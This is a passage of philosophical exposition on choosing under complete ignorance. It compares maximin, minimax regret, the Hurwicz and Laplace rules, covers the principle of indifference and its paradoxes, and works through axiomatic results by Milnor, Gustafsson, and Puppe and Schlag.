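The choice of a₄ is a little awkward, because a fair coin toss between a₁ and a₃ weakly dominates it. The toss has the same largest regret as a₄, 1, and no other mixture has a smaller one. Savage therefore adds a "principle of admissibility", under which the agent discards any weakly dominated options among those with the smallest maximum regret. If she is willing to randomise, she tosses the coin instead of choosing a₄.

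The case for minimax regret is that it gives weight to the states in which the choice matters. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe a planner who considers several scenarios, including a disaster in which every plan does badly. Under maximin, the planner picks the plan that is least bad in the disaster, even if the plans hardly differ there and differ greatly in every other scenario. Under minimax regret, the disaster counts for little because no plan would have helped much.

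The four-act table shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose someone promises the agent a bonus of 2 units if s₃ is true, whatever she chooses. The promise gives her no reason to change her mind, but it raises the worst outcome of a₁ from 0 to 1, so maximin now ranks a₁ level with a₂. The regrets don't change, because the bonus raises every number in the s₃ column by the same amount. Anderson and Zachary mention that this makes minimax regret easier to apply in practice, since a planner deciding how many power stations Britain needs doesn't have to estimate what hydrogen heating would cost the country if that cost is the same for every plan.

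Maximin can also lead an agent to ignore evidence. The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann gave an example that Savage discusses. A person watches many tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and must then state a number q between 0 and 1 as her forecast that the next toss will be heads. She pays a fine of (1 − q)² if it is heads and q² if it is tails. If the chance of heads is p, her expected fine is

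(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Maximin requires the forecaster to state one half, even if she has just seen a thousand heads in a row. With a forecast of one half, the fine is exactly 1/4 whatever happens, and if the coin is fair, every other forecast has a higher expected fine. The expected fine is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is her forecast and p is the coin's probability of heads. No forecast can avoid the second term, so regret counts only (q − p)². The forecast that minimises the largest regret depends on the tosses she has seen.

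Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. The difference is small and depends on treating the scenarios as equally likely.

If the agent had probabilities, she would choose the same act whether she minimized expected regret or maximized expected utility, because the best available utility in each state is the same for every act. Using regrets changes the recommendation only when she compares acts by their maximum regret.

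An agent who follows minimax regret accepts the deal with the plastic bag, since refusing could leave her a million pounds short and accepting could leave her only a penny short. But the statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Luce and Raiffa quote, objected that this rule can also let a tiny advantage in one state outweigh a large advantage in another. He also doubted that differences in utility measure regret at all, since a fall from 11 to 9 and a fall from 5 to 3 may not be equally regrettable.

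Savage accepts the complaint about tiny advantages and gives an example due to Herman Rubin. Someone wants to estimate a coin's chance of heads from 100,000 tosses, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the share of heads, but minimax regret recommends shifting it slightly towards one half. The shifted estimate does better only if the true chance is within about 0.04 of one half, and then by less than 1 per cent. Outside that range, the plain share does better by a growing margin. Most statisticians would use the plain share, and Savage concludes that minimax regret is at best a rule of thumb.

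### An added act changes the recommendation

Chernoff considered his third objection very serious. Suppose the agent discovers a further act, a₆, with payoffs (4, 0, 0, −1). None of the three rules gives an agent who lacks probabilities a reason to choose it. Maximin rejects it because of the −1, the Hurwicz rule never ranks it above a₃, and minimax regret rejects it because its largest regret is 4, in s₂. Someone confident of s₁ would want a₆, but that person wouldn't be ignorant of the probabilities.

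But the new act raises the best available utility in s₁ from 2 to 4, so every other act's regret in s₁ goes up by 2.

| | Largest regret without a₆ | Largest regret with a₆ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 2 |
| a₂ | 3 | 3 |
| a₃ | 2 | 4 |
| a₄ | 1 | 3 |
| a₆ | – | 4 |

The recommendation moves from a₄ to a₁, even though the agent has learned nothing about the states, the payoffs of a₁ and a₄ haven't changed, and she won't choose a₆. Minimax regret therefore violates menu independence, the condition that the ranking of two acts should not depend on whether a third is available.

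This can do harm when other people choose the options. Anderson and Zachary warn that if a planner uses minimax regret to choose among projects from competing firms, the firms can manipulate the decision. A firm could submit a project that has no hope of winning, just to make a rival's project look worse in one scenario.

Comparing the acts two at a time, with regret calculated within each pair, does not solve this problem because the comparisons can form a cycle. Luce and Raiffa give an example with three acts that pay (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10). The first act beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so there is no best act.

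An additional option can reasonably change a choice when its availability is evidence about the other options. Luce and Raiffa describe a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon, then switches to steak when he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He hates both, but he thinks that only good restaurants serve them, so he now trusts the steak. His switch is sensible, but it doesn't support minimax regret, because the availability of a₆ gives the agent no evidence about which state is true.

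A better defence is that regret depends on which options were available. Nobody could reproach the agent for missing a₆ if it was never on offer, but adding it to the menu means that choosing a₄ exposes her to a new shortfall of 3 in s₁. Menu independence is therefore the wrong condition to impose on someone who cares about the gap between what she got and what she could have had.

This defence works only if she cares about that distance, and if she does, what she learns afterwards matters. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, considers three acts whose payments in three states are ($10, $10, $2), ($1, $30, $1) and ($4, $18, $7). If utility is proportional to money and the agent will learn the state, the largest regrets are 20, 9 and 12, so she picks the second act. Suppose instead that she will learn only how much she receives. If she takes the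 first act and gets $10, the state may be one in which no other act pays more. On Bonanno's account, she regrets her choice only if she knows that she could have done better, so the largest regret of the first act falls to 5 and she picks that act. He cites experiments, all with known odds, in which people tended to prefer options that kept them from learning how the alternative would have turned out.

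So if regret is a feeling, the standard rule is wrong whenever the agent won't find out what she missed. Savage avoided the word "regret" because he found it "charged with emotion", and used "loss" to mean the size of the agent's error. But if regret measures only error, it is harder to see why an act she rightly rejects should change which error is worst.

Savage granted that it would be absurd for a customer to switch from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese. He found the same behaviour less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available. Here the members' opinions take the place of the states, and a fair compromise can depend on what each member could have had. For a single agent, he defended the rule only as a practical aid where no one can say which act is best. In his preface to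 the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### The Hurwicz rule

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, introduced his rule in 1951 in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission. Each act receives the value

H(a) = α × [max over s of u(a, s)] + (1 − α) × [min over s of u(a, s)]

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the rule is maximin. With α = 1 it is "maximax", which looks only at the best outcome. Some writers, including Luce and Raiffa, put α on the worst outcome instead.

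The Hurwicz rule is appealing because it lets an agent be less pessimistic than maximin requires. If utility is proportional to money, an agent accepts Schwarz's deal as long as α is above about one in a hundred million.

A less obvious appeal of the Hurwicz rule is the argument for considering only an act's best and worst outcomes. According to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz cared more about this feature than about the weighted average. Suppose one act yields 0 in a single state and 1 in 99 others, and another act yields 1 in that single state and 0 in the others. Most people prefer the first. Luce and Raiffa reply on Hurwicz's behalf that this preference assumes the true state is more likely to be among the 99, which a completely ignorant agent has no right to assume. Someone else could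 have described the same problem with the 99 states merged into one. If the number of states doesn't matter, the acts can differ only in which outcomes are possible, and both can yield either 0 or 1.

The Hurwicz rule ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Compare a₃, with payoffs (0, 4, 0, 0), to an act with payoffs (3, 4, 0, 3). The second is better by 3 units in two states and never worse, but both acts have a best outcome of 4 and a worst outcome of 0, so the rule ranks them equally for every value of α. Maximin can be defended because it offers a guarantee. An agent who uses the Hurwicz rule already counts an outcome other than the worst, and it is hard to explain why she counts the 4 but ignores the 3s.

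Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, studied rules in which the extreme outcomes dominate the comparison but the other outcomes still have a second-order effect. An agent who uses these rules has to give up the transitivity of indifference. She may be indifferent between one act and a second, and between the second and a third, and still prefer the first to the third.

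The agent also has to choose α. In the four-act table, she takes a₂, whose payoffs vary least, if α is 0.24, but a₃, whose payoffs vary most, if α is 0.26. Luce and Raiffa suggest that she find her α from an easy choice between an act that yields 0 or 1 depending on the state and an act that yields x for certain. The first act has a Hurwicz value of α, so if she is indifferent between the two when x is 3/8, her α is 3/8. She can then use this α in harder problems.

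This procedure measures α without justifying it. Evidence can't justify it either, because if she had evidence that good outcomes were more common than bad ones, she would no longer be ignorant. A defender could answer that α expresses an attitude, as the function R does in Buchak's theory of risk, and that attitudes don't need evidence. That seems fair when a person chooses for herself, but it is less convincing when an official chooses for the public, since two officials with the same information could make opposite choices and neither could show that the other was mistaken.

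Large values of α also give odd results for coin tosses. Luce and Raiffa consider two acts that pay (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). With α = 3/4, each has a value of 3/4. A fair coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and a value of only 3/8. The agent is indifferent between the two acts, yet she prefers either one to letting a coin decide between them.

Pettigrew proposes a broader rule in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*. The agent sorts an act's payoffs from worst to best, as in leximin, and gives a weight to every position in the list instead of only the first and last. The weights add up to 1 and are the same for every act. With weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, from worst to best, the values are 1.1 for a₁, 1.0 for a₂ and 0.8 for both a₃ and a₄. The act that pays (3, 4, 0, 3) now scores 2.3 and beats a₃. If every weight is above zero, an act always scores higher than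 any act it dominates.

The generalised rule conflicts with Hurwicz's argument that the number of columns is irrelevant, since dividing a state in two makes the sorted list longer. Its weights are also harder to justify. For a table with four states, the agent needs three independent numbers, where Hurwicz asked for one, and she needs new weights whenever the number of states changes. Equal weights might seem the least arbitrary choice. The value of each act is then its average payoff over all the states, which is the Laplace rule.

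## Should an ignorant agent treat every state as equally likely?

Averaging an act's payoffs over all the states amounts to giving every state the same probability. In 1774 Laplace proposed that someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should do just that. According to the philosopher of science John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, it was the economist John Maynard Keynes who named this the principle of indifference, in 1921. With n states, the Laplace rule gives an act the value

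L(a) = [u(a, s₁) + u(a, s₂) + … + u(a, sₙ)] / n

Since n is the same for every act, the agent can simply compare totals.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| a₃ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a₄ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The Laplace rule selects a₁, maximin selects a₂, minimax regret selects a₄, and the Hurwicz rule selects a₃ for most values of α. Each of the four acts is therefore selected by at least one rule.

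The Laplace rule avoids several faults of the other three. It respects weak dominance, because every outcome counts towards the total. An act's total depends only on its own payoffs, so a new option can't change the ranking of the old ones. The agent also doesn't have to choose an α.

The principle of indifference is also hard to do without. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Someone with no further evidence would be making a mistake if she felt confident that the gardener did it. Schwarz asks which norm of rationality she would be violating, if not the principle of indifference.

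### Splitting a state

Suppose s₂ covers two possibilities, s₂′ and s₂″, and every act has the same outcome in both. The agent could give each its own column.

| | s₁ | s₂′ | s₂″ | s₃ | s₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a₃ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| a₄ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each column now has a probability of 1/5, so the two halves of s₂ have a combined probability of 2/5, up from 1/4 before the split. Act a₃ yields a payoff only in those two columns, so it rises from joint last to first, even though the agent has learned nothing about the world and none of her payoffs has changed.

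If she splits s₃ into three instead, a₂ wins with a total of 6. Using five columns for s₁, two each for s₂ and s₃, and one for s₄ amounts to giving them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. By choosing the number of columns for each state, she can reproduce any probabilities that are fractions above zero. Unless something settles how to divide the states, the Laplace rule hardly constrains her.

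The same thing can happen on the mountain road. With two states, the second driver, who cares more about arriving early, takes the pass because it averages 5 and the valley road is worth only 3. If she lists closure by snow, rockfall and roadworks as separate states, the pass averages 2.5 and she takes the valley road.

The standard objection to the Laplace rule is that it counts two copies of a state as two equally probable states. Binmore considers this fatal and asks why we should count them that way if we are completely ignorant about the states. Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule don't have this problem, because copying a state adds no new best outcome, worst outcome or regret. Gustafsson replies that any rule that meets a few other plausible conditions is also sensitive to how one divides the states, so the objection would count against those rules too. But this reply doesn't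 help the agent decide how to divide the states in her decision table.

### The cube factory

A puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows that the problem also arises without artificial copies. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nobody knows anything else about their size. How likely is it that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm? Half of the possible lengths are below 1 cm, which suggests 1/2. But the possible volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1, so treating every volume as equally likely gives 1/8.

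Someone now has a choice between 1 unit of utility for certain and 3 units if the side is shorter than 1 cm. The gamble's expected utility is 1.5 if she treats all lengths as equally likely and 0.375 if she treats all volumes as equally likely. She should therefore gamble if the cubes are described by length and decline if they are described by volume, though neither description is more natural.

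The agent can't rely on always using the finest division of the possibilities. Norton points out that lengths and colours have no finest division, since any interval splits into smaller ones. Even where a finest division exists, it may be the wrong one to use. Two coins in a display case can lie in four ways, and treating these as equally likely gives a 1/2 chance that exactly one coin shows heads. That is right if someone tossed the coins, but if a collector arranged them to show both sides of a rare coin, the chance is 1.

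Norton also gives a finite case in which two equally good divisions conflict. Someone has chosen a square on a diamond-shaped board, with rows of one, three, five, three and one squares. If the five rows are equally likely, the single squares at the top and bottom each have probability 1/5. Both lie in the middle column, so that column has probability at least 2/5. But the board looks the same turned on its side, so the columns could just as well be treated as equally likely, which would give the middle column a probability of only 1/5.

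Keynes warned that the principle of indifference could lead to contradictions. Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, reports that philosophers now widely reject it because of such paradoxes, although some have tried to rescue it with sets of probabilities.

### The search for privileged states

The paradoxes would disappear if one division of the states were the correct one. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct only if some possible act, whether or not the agent can choose it, has different outcomes in them. If only the available acts counted, adding an act could split one state into two and so change the ranking of the other acts, which would violate menu independence.

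This usually keeps the two halves of s₂ separate. None of the four acts distinguishes them, but some other possible act nearly always will. For example, if the halves are closure by snow and closure by rockfall, a bet on rockfall pays in only one of them. Gustafsson concedes that his proposal would probably greatly increase the number of states, and he offers it as a compelling idea, not as a solution.

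Gustafsson rejects giving equal probability to each distinct outcome of an act, rather than to each state, because it violates weak dominance. In the earlier tables, act a₁ can yield 0, 1 or 2, and a₅ can yield 0 or 2. Both average 1, so the agent would be indifferent between them even though a₁ weakly dominates a₅.

Schwarz tests Gustafsson's proposal with an example about ravens. You have seen 1,000 ravens, all black. Deal A pays £1 if the next raven is black, and deal B pays £1 if it isn't. A raven can be non-black in many ways, and possible acts distinguish between these ways, such as betting on a green raven or a white one, so the proposal keeps them separate.

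Suppose that ravens could have any of ten colours and that every assignment of colours to the ravens is equally likely. However many black ravens you have seen, the next one is black in only a tenth of the assignments consistent with what you have seen. Under this assumption, you should choose deal B, which Schwarz calls terrible advice. He adds that the number of states is probably infinite, and that it is then unclear whether any choice follows from the proposal.

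If she began by treating all the colour assignments as equally likely, the calculation shows that no number of sightings would change her expectations about the next bird, so having seen 1,000 ravens doesn't make her any less ignorant about it. To learn from experience, she needs a different starting point, such as giving equal probability to every possible number of black ravens in the population. After 1,000 black ravens, the chance that the next is black is then 1,001/1,002, a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The principle of indifference can therefore support either deal A or deal B, depending on which possibilities she treats as equally likely.

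In 2010, the philosopher Roger White proposed the weaker principle that two possibilities are equally probable if and only if the evidence is neutral between them. Dmitri Gallow, in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, counts Keynes as another advocate of this principle and contrasts it with Pettigrew's view that, without evidence, one should assign the same probability to every possibility one recognises.

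White's version handles the raven case well. Evidence of a thousand black ravens is not neutral between a black raven and a green one, so the agent can take deal A. Schwarz thinks a Laplace rule built on this principle looks acceptable if the agent can divide the states finely enough for her evidence to be neutral between them.

In the cube factory, if the evidence is neutral between the shorter and longer halves of the length range, it can't also be neutral among the eight one-cubic-centimetre intervals of volume, because the cubes in the shorter half are exactly those in the first interval. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent still has to find out which kind of neutrality she has, which the principle leaves open and the puzzle doesn't settle.

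An agent's evidence may neither favor one state nor be evenly balanced between them. Suppose a detective has a hazy witness against the gardener and some odd bank records against the cook. If this evidence were exactly balanced, even a slight extra clue against the cook would make him the more likely culprit. If the detective still can't say who is more likely after finding such a clue, her evidence had not been balanced, and White's principle gives her no probabilities to use.

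In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz considers using the simplicity of hypotheses to set their initial probabilities. He starts from Ray Solomonoff's measure of a hypothesis's complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data the hypothesis predicts. Simpler hypotheses get a higher initial probability, and equally complex ones get the same probability. "All ravens are black" is simpler than "the first 100 are black and the rest are white", so the agent can learn from the ravens she sees. The three murder suspects probably still get equal probabilities.

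But simplicity depends on the language used to state the hypotheses. For any theory, one could contrive a language that expresses it in a single letter. Schwarz thinks that one language must be privileged, but he doesn't know how to define it. He also finds it completely unclear what his principle implies for the cubes. His approach therefore replaces the problem of finding the right states with the problem of finding the right language, which anyone who wants to explain learning from experience may have to face anyway.

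### Equal probability and ignorance

Schwarz also has an objection that would apply even if someone found the right states. The Laplace rule requires an agent without degrees of belief to adopt some and then act on them, so he considers it a rule for agents who have probabilities rather than a rule for ignorance.

Norton reaches a similar conclusion from the paradoxes. He separates two ideas in Keynes's principle. The first, which is close to a truism, is that an agent with no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them alike. The second is the further assumption that she should do so by giving them equal probabilities, and Norton blames the paradoxes on this assumption.

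His argument uses the two coins again. If the agent knows nothing about how the coins came to be heads or tails, she has no more reason to expect "heads then tails" than "tails then heads", and no more reason to expect either of these than "exactly one head". All three should therefore have the same degree of support, I. But "exactly one head" just means that one of the other two is true, so if these were probabilities, I would have to equal I + I. That is only possible if I is zero, and if every possibility had zero probability, the total could not be 1. So no probability assignment can represent complete ignorance.

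By this standard, the agent who uses the Laplace rule on the four-act table is not neutral, because she thinks the true state is three times as likely to be among s₁, s₂ and s₃ as to be s₄. She needs evidence for this opinion about the world.

If she replies that her equal numbers are only weights, like those in Pettigrew's generalised rule, and that she has no opinion about which state is true, she loses the best argument for making them equal. A cautious agent who puts more weight on bad outcomes has no reason to change her weights unless the numbers are meant to reflect how likely the states are. Under Norton's alternative, the agent still doesn't know which act to choose, because degrees of support that don't add up like probabilities can't simply replace them in the formula for expected utility.

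### Does anyone ever lack probabilities?

Schwarz sees no reason why an agent couldn't assign at least vague or indeterminate probabilities to the states. Every rule he knows of that doesn't use probabilities gives terrible advice in some cases, and he thinks this helps explain why any minimally rational agent has them.

This shows why an agent would want probabilities, but it doesn't show that she has good ones.

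Knight and Keynes take the other side. In *Radical Uncertainty*, the economist John Kay quotes a 1937 article in which Keynes said that nobody could calculate the probability of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead, and wrote, "We simply do not know." Kay adds that it makes no sense to ask how probable it was that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019, although many people expected a pandemic at some point.

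Knight may support Kay's view less than Kay assumes. *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (LeRoy and Singell, 1987) argues that Knight accepted that people act as if they had probabilities, and that he used "uncertainty" for situations in which insurance markets collapse, for instance because insured people take less care. Kay regards this as rewriting history, but the dispute over what Knight meant doesn't settle the question about probabilities.

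One of Kay's arguments would also rule out probabilities that most people accept. He calls it meaningless to say that Philadelphia has a 0.7 probability of being the capital of Pennsylvania, because it either is the capital or it isn't. But a tossed coin lying under someone's hand is also either heads or tails, and most people would still put the chance of heads at one half.

### What a bet reveals

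The usual argument that everyone has probabilities appeals to betting. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) describes a bet as fair for an agent if she would be willing to take either side of it. Her degree of belief is then the price of a fair bet divided by the prize. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if the pass is open. If the driver would either buy or sell it for £7, her degree of belief that the pass is open is 0.7.

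These numbers must obey the laws of probability, or she can lose money for certain. If she would also pay £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if the pass is shut, someone can sell her both tickets for £12, and she will get back only £10 whatever happens. The mathematician Frank Ramsey argued this way in the 1920s, well before Savage.

Kay replies that rational people don't bet on most things. They say "I don't know" and keep their money, partly because a stranger who offers a bet probably knows more than they do. That is sound advice about bets with strangers, but the driver on the mountain road has to go one way or the other, and even staying at home is a choice with consequences.

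Her choice of road doesn't show whether she has a degree of belief about the pass. If the first driver maximises expected utility and takes the valley road, she must think that the chance of a closed pass is at least 20 per cent. But she would also take it if she followed maximin and had no view about the pass. To tell these cases apart, one would have to offer her the chance both to buy and to sell a ticket that pays £10 if the pass is open. A driver who follows maximin would pay nothing for the ticket, since the pass may be shut, and wouldn't sell one for less than £10, since it may be open. She has no fair price for the ticket, so on the betting interpretation she has no degree of belief that the pass is open.

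One could say that her degree of belief is indeterminate, ranging from zero to one. Schwarz allows for indeterminate probabilities, but a range that wide amounts to ignorance. To show that ignorance never occurs, he needs an argument that a rational agent always has a narrower range.

Even when an agent names a fair price, being offered the bet may have changed her mind. According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, whether she accepts a bet depends on the degree of belief she would have if someone offered it to her, which may differ from her current one. When a garage owner offers the driver generous odds on the pass being open, she may start to suspect that it is shut. And someone who had never thought about the question may make up a number when pressed for one.

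Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses an approach that could avoid part of this difficulty by treating degrees of belief as partly dispositions to make certain choices. The driver could then have a degree of belief about the pass before anyone offers her a bet, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. But the disposition has to exist already. The bet plausibly reveals a probability if she names much the same price each time she is asked, however the question is worded. If her price changes with the wording, the question probably created the probability.

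A stable price could also be a bad guide to action. The social theorist Jon Elster remarked that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue in *Rationality of belief* that Savage's axioms demand only consistency, which doesn't separate rational beliefs from irrational ones. A driver who is sure that trolls have shut the pass can bet as consistently as one who has read the road authority's records. The economists also argue that people often have too little information to form a probability at all.

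Those who follow Keynes also need to show a case in which the evidence doesn't limit the probabilities at all, and a sensible way to choose in it. Kay recommends plans that are good enough and can survive unexpected events. But no plan survives every event, and it is hard to see how a planner could decide which threats to prepare for without some idea of which are more likely.

Their favourite examples don't seem to be cases of complete ignorance either. Before December 2019, a health minister could hardly have named the probability of a pandemic starting in Wuhan that month, but she would have thought it less likely than heads on a fair coin. That judgement limits the probability, so she faced ambiguity rather than complete ignorance. It also gave her a reason not to use the Laplace rule, which would put the chance at one half if her table had two columns, "outbreak" and "no outbreak".

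## Can any rule meet all the reasonable conditions?

Every rule so far gives bad advice on some table, but a better one might still exist. Milnor's axioms offer a way to find out. The method is slightly older than the final 1954 version of his paper. According to Pettigrew's post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz had already characterised his own rule using axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff.

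### Milnor's conditions

The table lists Milnor's ten conditions and adds weak dominance in the last row. Where asterisks mark a rule's conditions, no other rule meets all of them.

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering: the agent can compare any two acts, and her comparisons never run in a circle | yes* | yes* | yes* | yes* |
| Symmetry: the labels of acts and states don't matter | yes* | yes* | yes* | yes* |
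| Strict dominance | yes* | yes* | yes* | yes* |
| Continuity: a ranking that holds as payoffs approach a limit isn't reversed at the limit | yes* | yes* | yes* | yes |
| Scale: rescaling all the utilities changes nothing | yes | yes | yes* | yes |
| Menu independence | yes* | no | yes* | yes* |
| Limited menu independence: a new act changes nothing if it isn't the sole best act in any state | yes | yes* | yes | yes |
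| Bonus: adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state changes nothing | no | yes* | no | yes* |
| Splitting invariance | yes* | yes* | yes* | no |
| Mixture: if two acts tie, a fair coin toss between them is at least as good as either | yes* | yes* | no | yes |
| Weak dominance | no | no | no | yes |

Maskin restates the results for maximin, the Hurwicz rule and the Laplace rule. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) contains the result for minimax regret, with a modified bonus condition. The last row comes from Gustafsson. The "no" for the Hurwicz rule under mixture applies whenever α is above zero.

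The bonus condition leads to the Laplace rule. The acts (3, 1) and (2, 2) have the same total. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs in the first state and 1 from both in the second turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which tie by symmetry. Under the bonus condition, these subtractions don't affect the ranking, so the original acts tie as well. Any two acts with equal totals tie for the same reason, though the argument takes more steps when there are more states. Strict dominance then ranks acts with higher totals above those with lower totals.

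So a rule that meets ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, menu independence and the bonus condition must be the Laplace rule. But the Laplace rule violates splitting invariance, so no rule can meet all ten conditions.

The bonus condition is the easiest to doubt. Puppe and Schlag think it has little intuitive appeal and follow Chernoff in replacing it with a condition about risks the agent can't avoid. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets the act she chose, on heads, or a payoff that depends on the state but not on her choice, on tails. The condition says that the tails payoff shouldn't affect which act she chooses.

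Maximin violates this condition too. In the four-act table, suppose tails pays 4 in s₃ and s₄ and nothing in the other two states. Before the toss, a₁ has expected payoffs of (1, 1, 2, 2.5) and a₂ has (0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5), so maximin recommends a₁. After the coin lands heads, the payoffs are those in the original table, and maximin recommends a₂. A cautious agent could say that the chance of tails gave her some protection in s₃, and that she lost it when the coin landed heads. That explains why she changes her mind, but she still made a plan that she won't carry out.

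### Gustafsson's theorem

Someone who rejects the bonus condition can accept all of Milnor's other conditions, because maximin meets them. Binmore's shorter list of indispensable conditions contains ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, menu independence and splitting invariance. The Hurwicz rule meets all five.

Gustafsson shows that this list becomes inconsistent if weak dominance replaces strict dominance. The proof needs only the transitivity part of the ordering condition, which covers indifference as well as preference. It also uses a limited form of symmetry, under which the agent is indifferent between two acts if they are the only ones available, they differ only in that two states have swapped payoffs, and she doesn't think either state more probable than the other.

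The proof starts with two acts.

| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 |

Swapping the columns turns x into y, so by symmetry the agent is indifferent between x and y. We then split s₂ into two states with the same payoffs as s₂.

| | s₁ | s₂′ | s₂″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 2 |

By splitting invariance, she is still indifferent between x and y. Next, add a third act.

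| | s₁ | s₂′ | s₂″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Menu independence implies that adding the new act doesn't change how she ranks x and y, so she is still indifferent between them. To compare y and z, we can temporarily remove x from the menu.

| | s₁ | s₂′ | s₂″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Swapping s₁ and s₂″ turns y into z, so by symmetry she is indifferent between these two acts. By menu independence, she is still indifferent between them in the table with all three acts. She is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, so by transitivity she is indifferent between x and z. But z is better than x in s₂′ and equal to it in the other two states, so weak dominance requires her to prefer z, a contradiction.

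Gustafsson argues that the proof's symmetry condition does not assume equal probabilities, since maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule all satisfy it and none of them treats states as equally likely in general.

### Giving up weak dominance

Without weak dominance, the agent can be indifferent between (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) without contradiction, and this indifference is a step towards another theorem. An intermediate act such as (2, 1.5, 1) is at least as good as the first act in every state and no better than the second in any. If the agent never ranks an act below one that it equals or beats in every state, she must be indifferent between all three. Neither the middle payoff nor the number of states in which each payoff occurs then affects her ranking.

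Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved the general result in 1972. Maskin's version assumes symmetry, splitting invariance and the mild dominance condition just used. It also assumes that the agent chooses consistently across menus, meaning that if a menu shrinks but keeps some of its best acts, those are exactly the best acts on the smaller menu. Any rule that meets these conditions ranks acts by their best and worst outcomes alone. Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule all meet the conditions, as does a rule that compares worst outcomes first and uses best outcomes only to break ties.

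*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) extends the result to an agent who can't list any states and knows only which outcomes each act could have, so she can't apply dominance state by state. If one act could lead to her first or third choice of outcome and another to her second or fourth, the first act might be better in every state, but she can't tell.

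Ben Larbi and colleagues replace the conditions about states with the assumption that if every possible outcome of one act is better than every possible outcome of another, adding the same possible outcome to both doesn't reverse their ranking. Together with consistency across menus, this again implies that only the best and worst outcomes of each act can affect the ranking. This rules out ranking acts by their median outcome or by the average of their possible outcomes, although other writers have given axioms for both.

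The mixture condition then leaves only the worst outcome relevant. Suppose acts (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) are available. They tie by symmetry, and a fair coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (0, 4, 4), which must be at least as good as either. Since only the best and worst outcomes matter, an act that ranges from 0 to 4 is at least as good as one that ranges from 0 to 8. By the same argument, a range from 0 to 2 is at least as good as a range from 0 to 4, and so on. By continuity, getting 0 for certain is at least as good as an act that ranges from 0 to 8. It can't be better, because its payoff isn't higher in any state, so the two are equally good. The best outcome therefore makes no difference, and the agent is following maximin.

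This derivation has a gap when some states are much worse than others. Puppe and Schlag consider a firm that will face either a recession or a boom, where every payoff in the recession is lower than any payoff in the boom.

| | Recession | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 0 | 20 |
| Second act | 1 | 10 |

Suppose that 0 and 1 are the only payoffs possible in a recession, and 10, 20 and 25 are the only ones possible in a boom. Maximin picks the second act. The firm could instead rank acts by their worst payoff in the good states and ignore the bad states. This rule picks the first act, and it meets every condition that was supposed to single out maximin. Symmetry is the only condition that compares payoffs across states, and it can't be applied to the recession and the boom because no payoff is possible in both.

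Puppe and Schlag prove that maximin is again the only rule if the payoff ranges overlap by more than a single point and the agent meets a further condition. Replacing every act with a lottery between that act and one fixed outcome, with the same known odds each time, must not change her ranking. They find that the result for minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way. So the axioms give less support to maximin when one state is a disaster whatever people do, which is when they are most tempted to use it.

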